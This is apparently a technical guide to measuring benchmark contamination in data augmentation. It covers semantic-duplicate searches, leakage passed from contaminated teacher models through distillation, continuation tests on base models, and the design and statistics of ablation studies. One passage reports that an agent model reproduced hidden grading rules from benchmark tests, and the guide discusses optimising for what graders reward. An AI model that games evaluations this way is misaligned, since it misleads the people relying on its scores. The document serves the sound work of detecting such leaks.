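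The methods work best together. Tracing sources and matching word sequences are quick enough to do first. The slower search then covers what remains, and it is practical for fine-tuning data. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight specialised processors to compute embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text, and most fine-tuning sets are a tiny fraction of that size.

### What a teacher can pass on

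If a teacher model has trained on the test, it can pass on some of what it learned through examples that have nothing to do with the test. One channel is knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. In its classic form, the student receives the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer, and training minimises a combination of two errors:

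L = (1 − α) L_hard + α L_soft

L_hard measures how far the student is from the correct answers, L_soft measures how far it is from the teacher's probabilities, and α sets the balance between them.

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2025), in *Data Laundering*, deliberately trained teacher models on benchmark test sets and then used them to train student models on other questions. One teacher, a very small version of BERT trained on the GPQA-Diamond questions, scored 95% on them. Its student, a model of the same size, trained only on medical exam questions but scored 73.9% on GPQA-Diamond. A model of that size trained on the same kind of data without the teacher scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing. A student still reached 48.5% when the teacher's probabilities counted for only a tenth of the training objective.

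A plausible explanation is that memorising the test changes weights that the teacher also uses for other questions. The teacher's probabilities for the medical questions then shift slightly, and a student that learns to match them changes its own weights in a similar direction. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* reports a related effect, in which students trained on a teacher's probabilities scored above chance on items that the teacher had memorised but the students had never been shown.

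The effect was much smaller in larger models. Llama 3.2 students with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored 30 to 39% on GPQA-Diamond after learning from contaminated teachers. The main comparison includes no Llama students with clean teachers, so the leak's contribution to these scores is unclear.

Luo, Vázquez and colleagues dispute that this is a general danger in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, a reply at ICLR 2026. On all eight classification benchmarks they tested, contaminated teachers raised their students' scores by less than direct training on the test did, and the increase was statistically significant on only two. They conclude that distillation usually removes most of the leakage and could even be used to clean a contaminated model. The exceptions arose mainly when a benchmark's training and test data differed greatly. When the researchers widened that gap on two benchmarks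 that had shown little leakage, the leakage grew. This may explain the earlier result, because medical exam questions are quite unlike most of GPQA.

Many developers who augment data see only a teacher's text, not its probabilities. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested this case with small Qwen and Gemma models. They fine-tuned two teachers on GPQA questions, which raised their GPQA-Diamond scores from 24% and 29% to 57% and 65%. The teachers then wrote responses to general instructions, and four students trained on those responses gained 4.8 points on average. Students trained only on number sequences from the same teachers gained 3.2 points. As Luo and colleagues would predict, most of the teachers' advantage did not reach the students, but some did.

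Mansurov and colleagues repeated the experiment for one student with a clean teacher. Training on the clean teacher's responses to general instructions did not change the student's score, whereas training on the contaminated teacher's responses raised it by 5.1 points. Number sequences from the clean teacher raised the score by 2.0 points, and those from the contaminated teacher raised it by 3.5. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 1.5-point difference amounts to three questions and could easily be chance. The evidence that contamination passes from teacher to student is therefore stronger for ordinary text than for number sequences.

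None of the text searches would detect this kind of leak, because the student's training data contain no test items. A developer can ask what data the teacher was trained on, but few companies publish that. It is safer to report a score on a benchmark that appeared after the teacher's training ended.

### What the base model already contains

A base model may have trained on the test before any augmentation begins. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of the test in what the model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) uses a continuation test. The researchers give a base model a few solved examples and one test question, as in a normal evaluation, but let it keep writing after it has answered. Base models are built to continue text, so the model then writes more questions in the same format. If these are other questions from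 the test set, the model has very probably trained on them.

The researchers count a match only if the model reproduces the complete question, all answer options or other accompanying text, and the reference answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase or a different program that solves the same problem doesn't count. They exclude any question that appeared in the prompt. In one case, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling of "example".

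| Share of test items reproduced (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA (main set) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

The WinoGrande figures are a false alarm. That benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can often write the other without having trained on it. The researchers also warn that finding no matches does not prove that the training data were clean. A model trained on paraphrases, as Soofi S was, might never reproduce the original wording.

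The study distinguishes "benchleaking", in which a benchmark's own test items enter training, from "benchmaxxing", in which developers optimise for a benchmark without using those items. Benchmaxxing can involve writing similar questions, practising the answer format or guessing what the grader rewards, so it is broader than training on the test task. Reproduced test items point to a leak, whereas a high score that falls when someone alters the tasks, as in MaxxBench, suggests optimisation. Paraphrased test items are hard to classify because they give the model the content of the test but may leave only a fall in score as evidence.

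For AI agents, the leaked material can be the grading rules. The researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for tasks from Terminal-Bench, which are graded with hidden tests. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task did not mention any. An automatic judge found hidden rules in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the model's predecessor, Kimi-K3. The model could have guessed the vocal ranges, since typical ranges are well known among musicians, but guessing is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two models.

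### Why zero credit is a lower bound

The study's Anti-Hack score gives zero credit for every reproduced item. This correction moved ERNIE from first place (an average of 85.17) to last (68.55). MiMo's average fell from 80.01 to 75.03, while Hy3 and DeepSeek each lost less than 1.5 points and finished at 78.55 and 76.48.

The zero-credit score counts only correct answers to questions that the model did not reproduce. Without the leak, the model would presumably still have answered those questions correctly, and it might also have solved some of the leaked ones. The zero-credit score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, too low by however many leaked questions the model could have solved by itself.

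ERNIE's results show how wide the range can be. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, gives the model's accuracy on the questions it did not reproduce.

| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (%) | Original score | Items reproduced | Zero-credit score | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 96.3 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 85.4 | 14.2 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 80.1 | 17.2 | 86 |

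The model reproduced all but 6 of the 164 HumanEval problems, and it solved all six. Its zero-credit score, which gives no credit for reproduced problems, is therefore 3.7%. This is the highest score it could have achieved, so the score is almost useless for measuring how well the model can program. Accuracy on the six remaining problems is not a reliable estimate either, because the sample is very small and those problems may be easier or harder than the leaked ones.

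Test items may also have leaked without appearing in the model's output. If so, even the zero-credit score is too high to be a lower bound. The bound holds only if the continuation test found every leaked item that the model answered correctly because of the leak.

The change in ranking therefore shows that ERNIE's first place depends on items it had probably trained on, but not that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models. If the test found every such item, ERNIE's average without the leak would be between 68.55 and 85.17, a range that includes the other three models' scores.

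### Fine-tuning a contaminated base model

A leak in the base model raises the score both before and after augmentation, but its effect may not cancel out when a developer reports only the gain. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that suggests this. They pretrained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but around 100 copies raised it sharply.

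The researchers then fine-tuned the models on MATH's legitimate training set and measured how well they predicted the test solutions. Models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test improved, while those that had seen more than 10 got worse, probably because fine-tuning made them forget solutions they had memorised. The same training data therefore appeared helpful or harmful depending on how many copies of the test the base model had already seen.

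These models were too small to solve competition problems without the leak. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, however many copies the models had trained on. Larger models can solve some problems without a leak, and fine-tuning can improve that ability, so the balance between learning and forgetting may differ for them. Still, a developer whose score falls after augmentation should check the base model for leaked items before discarding the new data, because the model may have lost memorised answers while getting better at the task.

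## Designing an ablation study of an augmentation gain

All arms of an ablation study use the same base model and the same test. Only the training data differ, so the gap in scores between two arms measures the effect of that difference. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, for example, examines a small puzzle-solving model by changing one component at a time, such as the number of altered copies of each puzzle. In a study of an augmentation gain, each arm should differ from the next in only one possible cause of the gain.

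### Choosing the arms

Suppose a developer has 2,000 NLI pairs and uses a language model to write 8,000 more. The benchmark presents its 1,000 test pairs as multiple-choice questions. Training on all 10,000 pairs raises accuracy from 70.0 to 79.0%, but a search finds 500 new pairs that look like semantic duplicates of test items. The developer trains for three passes through the data in batches of 50, which makes 120 steps for the original pairs and 600 for the full set. Five arms can divide up the gain:

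| Arm | Training data | Steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,000 original pairs | 120 | 70.0 |
| Extra training | Five copies of each original pair | 600 | 72.0 |
| Format | Original pairs and 8,000 multiple-choice questions on other subjects | 600 | 73.5 |
| Cleaned | Original pairs, 7,500 new pairs and 500 clean replacements for the suspected leaks | 600 | 76.0 |
| Full | Original pairs and all 8,000 new pairs | 600 | 79.0 |

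The extra-training arm controls for the additional training steps that a larger dataset usually brings, which can help even if the new examples teach the model nothing. *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario* (Piedboeuf and Langlais, 2024) included such an arm in tests of BERT with 10 or 20 training examples. Copies of the original texts worked about as well as word edits and back-translations, while new texts written by a language model often did better. Another arm added human-labelled examples, which shows how much room for improvement the augmentation leaves.

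The format arm needs questions that match the benchmark's instructions, number of options and answer style, but cover subjects such as chemistry or history that don't require comparing a premise with a hypothesis. Without this arm, the developer can only guess at the effect of format. In *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025) expanded a speech model's training data with questions taken from web pages and answers written by a language model, and saw a large gain in spoken question answering. They suspect that the question-and-answer format helped, but the new data also covered different topics from the old, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of format from that of topic.

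The result may also depend on which questions the developer picks for the format arm. *Training on the Test Task* used this kind of practice to make models comparable before testing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that on reasoning tasks, different practice sets can give the same model substantially different scores. Even a benchmark's own training data may not match its test well. For example, MMLU's training data focuses on reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge. Developers may therefore want to run the format arm with at least two unrelated sets of questions.

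In the cleaned arm, the developer replaces the suspected leaks instead of deleting them, so the dataset stays the same size. Spiesberger and colleagues did the reverse in one experiment, replacing 500 of 10,000 clean examples with semantic duplicates of test items in one arm and exact copies in another. In the NLI example, the replacements should come from the same generator, with the same instructions and label mix. Otherwise the swap would change the style of the data as well as remove the leaks.

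### Keeping size, tuning and stopping equal

The last four arms all train on 10,000 examples, counting copies, for 600 steps. If the new examples are much longer than the originals, as reasoning traces often are, the arms will train on different amounts of text, so the developer should match the number of tokens instead of steps.

Tuning means trying out settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers tend to put more effort into tuning the method they hope will win. When Piedboeuf and Langlais tuned BERT carefully and trained it for longer without augmentation, its scores improved by more than earlier studies had gained from augmenting their data. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore account for an entire augmentation gain.

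Giving every arm the same settings does not solve this problem, because the best settings depend on the data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version gave the better model. Augmented sets contain many near-duplicates, so their best learning rate may also differ from that of the original data. It is fairer to give each arm the same number of tuning trials and use the best settings found for that arm.

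To check whether the number of trials is sufficient, developers can run more and see whether the gap between arms changes. *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (2020) did this after 30 trials per arm, and further tuning changed the benefit of augmentation by less than 0.15 points. For developers who cannot tune each arm separately, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing datasets at a very low learning rate. In their experiments, the resulting ranking of 23 datasets nearly matched that of a larger, fully tuned model. But they measured how well models predicted text after pretraining, so the method may not work for benchmark scores after fine-tuning.

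The arms also need the same stopping rule, because the gap between them can change during training. In their experiment with 500 duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on benchmark questions that had not leaked. After five passes through the data, the contaminated and clean arms were indistinguishable. After ten, the contaminated arm led by 11.4 points, partly because the clean arm had dropped from 57.4% to 51.0%. A developer who chose the stopping point after seeing these scores could have reported either result.

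The developer can fix the number of training steps in advance, or save the model at regular intervals and keep the version that does best on a validation set, a separate set of questions for making such choices. With the second method, each arm trains for at most 600 steps. The validation questions should be original ones with no paraphrases in the training data, because questions that resemble the augmented data will favour the arms trained on it.

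### Dividing up the 9 points

Subtracting each arm's score from the next gives the following split:

| Step | Gain in points | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline to extra training | 2.0 | More training steps |
| Extra training to format | 1.5 | Practice with multiple-choice questions |
| Format to cleaned | 2.5 | Content of the clean new pairs |
| Cleaned to full | 3.0 | Suspected leaks |
| Total | 9.0 | |

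At most 2.5 of the 9 points look like better inference, and even those could come from a shortcut. Suppose the developer finds that "not" predicts the contradiction label in the new pairs, and builds a second test of 1,000 items in which the word is equally common under every label. The format arm scores 60.0% on this test and the cleaned arm 60.2%. The clean new pairs improved accuracy by 2.5 points when "not" helped predict the label but by only 0.2 points when it didn't, as expected if they had mainly taught the model this cue.

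A difference of 0.2 points is also uncertain. If the two arms disagree on 90 of the 1,000 items, 46 in favour of the cleaned arm and 44 in favour of the format arm, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.7 to 2.1 points. That interval excludes a real gain of 2.5 points but not one of 1 or 2, so the developer would need a larger balanced test to rule out a modest improvement. Both arms also score far lower on the balanced test than on the benchmark. The original pairs may already have taught the model the same cue, or the balanced items may be harder.

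To test the explanation more directly, the developer can train another arm on the cleaned arm's data, with "not" balanced across the labels and the dataset size unchanged. If accuracy on the original benchmark falls from 76.0% to about 73.5%, the cue was probably responsible for the 2.5-point gain. If accuracy stays near 76.0%, the model learned something else from the new pairs, such as another cue or the task itself.

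### Testing a difference on the same items

The 3.0-point gap between the cleaned and full arms could be luck, because another set of 1,000 questions might have suited the cleaned arm better. Since both arms answered the same questions, the developer can compare them item by item:

| | Full arm right | Full arm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned arm right | 730 | 30 |
| Cleaned arm wrong | 60 | 180 |

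The two arms agree on 910 items, which say nothing about which one is better. If the arms were equally good, the other 90 items should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (60 − 30) / √90 ≈ 3.2

Here b is the number of items only the full arm got right, and c is the number only the cleaned arm got right. If the two arms were equally good, a z at least this far from zero in either direction would occur about twice in 1,000 tests.

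A test that ignores the pairing would miss the difference. Treating 76.0% and 79.0% as results from two separate sets of 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 1.9 points and a z of only 1.6. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the advantage with the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

A and B are the two models' scores on one question, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes the covariance positive and reduces the variance of the difference. Dividing that variance by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the paired standard error, here 0.94 points, which again gives a z of about 3.2.

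If a model's answers vary between attempts, the developer can reduce this noise by averaging several answers per question. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing and averaging together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test evaluates whether two trained models would differ in accuracy on other questions of the same kind. It does not account for how the results might change if the developer trained the models again. Each run depends on a random seed, which typically sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. Two runs on identical data can therefore produce models that differ in accuracy, and with enough test items McNemar's test will correctly detect that difference,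 even though it comes from the seed and not the data.

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) compared five tests and recommended McNemar's for methods that researchers can train only once. Dietterich preferred a test based on ten training runs where possible, because it also measures variation from the choice of training data.

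Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, found a statistically significant gain that disappeared when they retrained with new seeds. They fine-tuned a model to pick the one true statement about an image from three options. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples lowered the error rate on 1,000 test items from 4.9 to 3.9%, and the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero. When they trained both versions again with three new seeds, the average error rates were 3.97 and 4.03%.

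Variation between seeds can be much larger. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In the weakest run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Recording format failures for every run helps a developer tell whether a low score reflects poor reasoning or wrongly formatted answers.

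A standard formula gives the number of runs per arm needed to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference d at the 5% level:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores between runs. It was 4.4 points in the Greek experiment, so by the formula, detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per arm, and detecting 3.2 points would take about 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not do that many runs in either case. Three runs are also too few to measure s well, and the 95% interval for s in the Greek experiment was 2.3 to 27.7 points. In Hoque and Hossain's experiment, s was below 0.4 points. Because s can differ this much between experiments, developers have to measure it for their own model and data.

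If s is 1 point in the NLI example, the formula gives three runs per arm for the 3.0-point leak effect and ten for the 1.5-point format effect. Because the formula treats s as known, it somewhat underestimates the runs needed when the number is this small. Suppose the developer trains the cleaned and full arms five times each, and the averages are again 76.0 and 79.0%. The standard error of the difference is √(1²/5 + 1²/5) = 0.63 points, so the gap is 4.7 standard errors. If the runs varied as much as in the Greek experiment, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the same gap could easily arise by chance.

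Repeated runs on the same test do not show how the arms would compare on other questions, which is the opposite weakness to that of McNemar's test. The developer can use a bootstrap to account for chance variation in both runs and questions. A program draws five runs from each arm at random, allowing repeats, then draws 1,000 questions in the same way and recalculates the difference between the arms. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for that difference.

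Each run should also use a new random draw of any data the developer samples, such as the format questions and the clean replacements. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) compared models trained on the unlabelled text of a test set with models trained on other text. With only one sample of data, either group was about equally likely to come out ahead.

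### Corrupted labels and random examples

In a corrupted-label arm, the developer keeps the added texts but shuffles their labels. This preserves the format and the proportion of each label but removes the link between each text and its correct label. If this arm scores as well as the cleaned arm, the gain did not depend on correct labels and probably came from extra training, the format or familiarity with the kind of text.

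A lower score is harder to interpret. Shuffling the labels removes the link between "not" and contradiction along with everything else the labels could teach, so the drop does not show whether the gain came from a shortcut or from better inference. Wrong labels also lower the score themselves, so the drop may be larger than the benefit of correct labels. A score well below the format arm's 73.5% suggests that the wrong labels misled the model.

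Studies of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, can use random rewards as a similar control. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this to check whether reinforcement learning had taught their model to give answers in the requested form. Failures to do so almost disappeared with real rewards but not with random ones, so the improvement depended on what the rewards measured.

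A random-example arm tests whether the choice of added examples matters. If the developer used a quality score to choose 8,000 pairs from a pool of 50,000, the control is a random 8,000 from the same pool. Kirouane and Petrocheilos selected the 15,607 training examples with the best-structured reasoning and expected them to beat a random sample by more than 2 points. The scores were 69.5% and 69.0%, a gap far smaller than the variation between their seeds. This casts doubt on the selection method, but not on the value of the examples. To test their value, the developer would have to replace the examples with unrelated text of the same length.

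### What can distort the split

How the gain splits between the ingredients depends on the order in which the developer adds them, because their effects may overlap. Suppose one more arm, with the original pairs, 7,500 format questions and the 500 suspected leaks, scores 78.0%.

| Accuracy (%) | Without suspected leaks | With suspected leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Format questions | 73.5 | 78.0 |
| Clean new pairs | 76.0 | 79.0 |

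The leaks now add 4.5 points when they are added directly to the format questions, but only 3.0 when the clean new pairs are added first. The clean pairs add 2.5 points without the leaks and 1.0 with them. Neither order is the correct one, so the developer can report both or take the average, which gives 3.75 points for the leaks and 1.75 for the clean pairs. Testing every combination of four ingredients would take 16 arms, or 80 runs with five seeds each, so most developers will have to choose the combinations that matter for their claim.

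Real effects can overlap much more. Udandarao and colleagues found that two partly machine-written datasets improved their speech model by 0.8 and 7.2 points separately, but by only 0.7 to 1.4 points together. Combining the datasets also changed the proportions of the data, and they could not say which mixture would be best.

The cleaned arm may also still contain leaks. Even combined, the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed only 10.9% of the semantic duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP. Leaks that remain in the cleaned arm raise its score, so the developer will underestimate the effect of leakage and overestimate that of the clean content. If the search in the NLI example found only three quarters of the leaks, and each leak contributed equally, the leaks would account for 4.0 points instead of 3.0, and the clean content for 1.5 instead of 2.5.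 The error could be larger, because a few remaining duplicates may teach a model most of what the whole set would. The developer can add an arm with a stricter filter to see whether the score keeps falling.

A stricter leakage filter also removes more harmless examples. Some of those may be useful, and the drop in score from losing them would look like an effect of leakage. *FineVision* (2025), which describes a training set for models that process images and text, reports that models trained on other datasets scored 2.7 to 3.7 points lower after images that also appear in benchmarks were removed. Removing the same number of other images instead would show how much of such a drop comes from having less data.

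For the NLI example, a better control is to replace the suspected leaks with near misses, which are pairs on the same topics as the test items that do not reveal their answers. If accuracy stays at about 76.0%, topic similarity does not explain the 3.0 points. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on near misses for MuSR, and its score barely changed. But when they used near misses for ZebraLogic, many of which were much easier puzzles, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 22.9%, so poorly chosen replacements can themselves lower accuracy. They also found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data. Replacements should therefore match the leaked examples in difficulty, which the developer can estimate from how often the base model solves them.

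It takes less compute to leave the training data alone and drop the suspected items from the test. Udandarao and colleagues compared the resulting scores with those after dropping the same number of random items. This comparison accounts for the smaller test but not for the possibility that the leaked questions were easier. Dropping items also misses any benefit that leaks bring to the remaining questions. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos removed leaked logic questions from their test, some models' scores moved by 0.7 points and others' by 22.2, so a developer who tries this should rescore every arm.

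Finally, the developer must not use test scores to decide which arms, settings or seeds to report. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists reuse of the test set among the common flaws in model comparisons and recommends keeping tuning separate from testing. If ten arms are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Hoque and Hossain disclose that their best contest entry, with an error rate of 3.5%, was the best of ten on the test. The entry they would have chosen from validation scores had an error rate of 3.9%, and three new runs of the best entry's recipe averaged 4.1%.

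## What published ablation studies found

The developer in the NLI example ran an experimental arm for almost every suspected cause. Published studies have fewer arms, so each separates some causes of a gain and leaves others mixed. The experiments of Spiesberger and colleagues are the most relevant to augmented text because they studied semantic duplicates, which a paraphrasing model produces when given a test question.

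### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

The researchers worked mainly with Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data are public. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned the model on duplicates of one half (the seen half), and tested it on the original questions from both halves. If accuracy rises only on the seen half, the model has probably memorised answers. If it rises on both, the model has learned something the whole benchmark shares.

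The MuSR questions were 250 murder mysteries, each with two suspects. MuSR's publishers generated every story from a tree of facts and released the trees, so the researchers could control how much each duplicate differed from its original. In the closest version, GPT-4 wrote a new story from the same tree. In the other versions, the researchers first changed either one branch of suspicious facts or every branch about the innocent suspect, including motive and opportunity. The culprit and the reasoning needed to identify them stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote solutions, and the researchers trained Olmo 3 on the stories and solutions together.

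| Training data (accuracy in %) | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | Control (TrueDetective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New story, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| New story, one branch changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| New story, all the innocent suspect's branches changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar non-duplicates from Olmo's fine-tuning data | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
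| Similar non-duplicates from its reinforcement learning data | – | 65.3 | 26.7 |

Training on exact copies of the stories helped no more than training on rewritten versions. The model did as well on mysteries it had not trained on as on those it had, so a developer comparing the two halves would have found no sign of memorisation. Olmo 3's score on the control, TrueDetective, stayed flat, but this is weak evidence that the gain was narrow because the model scored close to chance there to begin with.

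The comparison with similar non-duplicates is also weaker than it looks. The researchers picked the items whose embeddings were closest to MuSR's, but the highest similarity was only about 0.4, and they found nothing resembling a MuSR puzzle in the data they searched. This arm therefore shows that loosely related text does not help, but not whether new murder mysteries would. For the unseen half, the duplicates were themselves new mysteries of the same kind, with different facts and culprits. Machine learning researchers have always accepted gains from such examples as legitimate. The problem is that people read a high MuSR score as a sign of general reasoning ability.

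The teacher-written solutions may also explain part of the gain. In a shorter run, Olmo 3 reached 86 to 87% on MuSR with solutions from Opus 4.5 and 81 to 83% with solutions from GPT-4.1 mini. Opus 4.5 itself scored 91.6% and GPT-4.1 mini 84.0%, so the student did better with the more accurate teacher. A comparison run trained on Opus 4.5's solutions to unrelated problems would have shown how much the model gained just from imitating a better reasoner.

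The results were different for ZebraLogic's logic puzzles and MBPP's short programming tasks.

| Training data (accuracy in %) | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC science questions) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrased puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Paraphrased, with clues shuffled and categories replaced | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
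| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On ZebraLogic, only exact copies helped. Paraphrasing made little difference, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy on both halves by more than 8 points. The researchers tentatively suggest that the changes added up until the puzzles and their solutions no longer resembled the test.

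The ZebraLogic halves were already contaminated because Olmo 3 had trained on about half of the benchmark during reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers reported scores of 28.4% before that stage and 32.9% after it. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leaked puzzles probably caused this rise, but they did not repeat the stage without those puzzles. The control is also a poor match because science questions have little to do with logic grids.

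On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by about 17 points on the seen half and hardly at all on the unseen half, which usually indicates memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points on both halves and by almost 12 on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, so the gain was not shallow by the definition of shallow generalization. Opus 4.5 had written five rewordings of each task and five alternative programs, with a comment above every line of code, and this variety may have taught the model something about programming in general. The gains are uncertain, however, because without item-by-item results they are only about 1.5 standard errors on the unseen half and about 2.2 on HumanEval.

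### Why filters miss most duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues tested standard filters on the duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. GPT-4's filter did best, removing 6.52% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.27% of the MBPP duplicates. GPT-3's filter removed 6.09% and 0.10%, the Olmo 3 developers' own filter removed 5.83% and 0.10%, and the pipeline described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed only 0.78% and 0.04%.

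The filters search for shared wording, but most of the duplicates have none. The researchers sorted 2,350 duplicates by type and found that 63% of those for CodeForces and 43% of those for MBPP described a different problem that the same algorithm solves. Only 10% of the CodeForces duplicates and 19% of the MBPP duplicates were ordinary paraphrases.

One of these pairs shows how broad the definition is. The MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any stretch of a binary string, and the training example is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The same short program solves both if each zero counts as 1 and each one as −1. A programming teacher would probably be pleased if a student solved the first problem after learning the second.

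Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate in the training data, partly because the tasks are so elementary. One asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line function in another programming language. Almost any large collection of code would contain such a function. Still, if the benchmark's tasks are this common in ordinary training data, a high score gives a developer little evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar problems.

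### A realistic dose

In the experiments on half a benchmark, Olmo 3 trained almost entirely on duplicates. To estimate a more natural rate, the researchers looked at the 0.1% of training examples most similar to each MBPP task. About 40% of these were duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test item. They applied this rate to MuSR by writing four duplicates of each of 125 seen mysteries and replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with them. A third arm used four exact copies of each mystery instead.

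| Accuracy on unseen MuSR items (%) | Before fine-tuning | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

After ten passes through the data, the models trained with semantic duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones on unseen mysteries, a statistically significant difference for all three models. Both Qwen models memorized almost every exact copy, scoring 99 and 100% on the seen half. With semantic duplicates, they scored 74 and 78% on that half, only a few points above their results on the unseen half.

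The result for Olmo 3 is the least certain because part of the lead comes from its clean arm getting worse after the fifth pass. Compared with the clean arm's earlier score of 57.4%, the lead shrinks to 5.0 points. The clean Qwen models improved between the fifth and tenth pass, so a decline can't explain their gaps. The significance tests don't account for variation between seeds because they compare questions rather than training runs, but the effect is less likely to be luck because it appeared in three models.

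The amount of duplication is realistic only in its rate per test item, which comes from MBPP. MBPP's tasks are common on the internet, whereas Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contain no duplicates of MuSR. Because the researchers duplicated 125 mysteries at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. The models also started at 50 to 55%, barely better than choosing between two suspects at random. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how to approach such stories, which the models could also have learned from mysteries unrelated to the test. The Qwen3 model trained on duplicates even improved slightly on the TrueDetective control.

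Spiesberger and colleagues describe benchmark gains as partly shallow, not illusory, and warn against reading their work as a debunking of language models. They also note that they could find the duplicates only because Olmo's developers publish their data, so it would be unfair to assume that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than models whose data is secret.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Augmentation can also be the main cause of a result that developers credit to something else. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a 27-million-parameter network trained only on puzzles, not a language model. In June 2025, its developers reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark unrelated to the ARC science questions. They credited the result to a brain-inspired design that pairs a slow planning module with a fast one.

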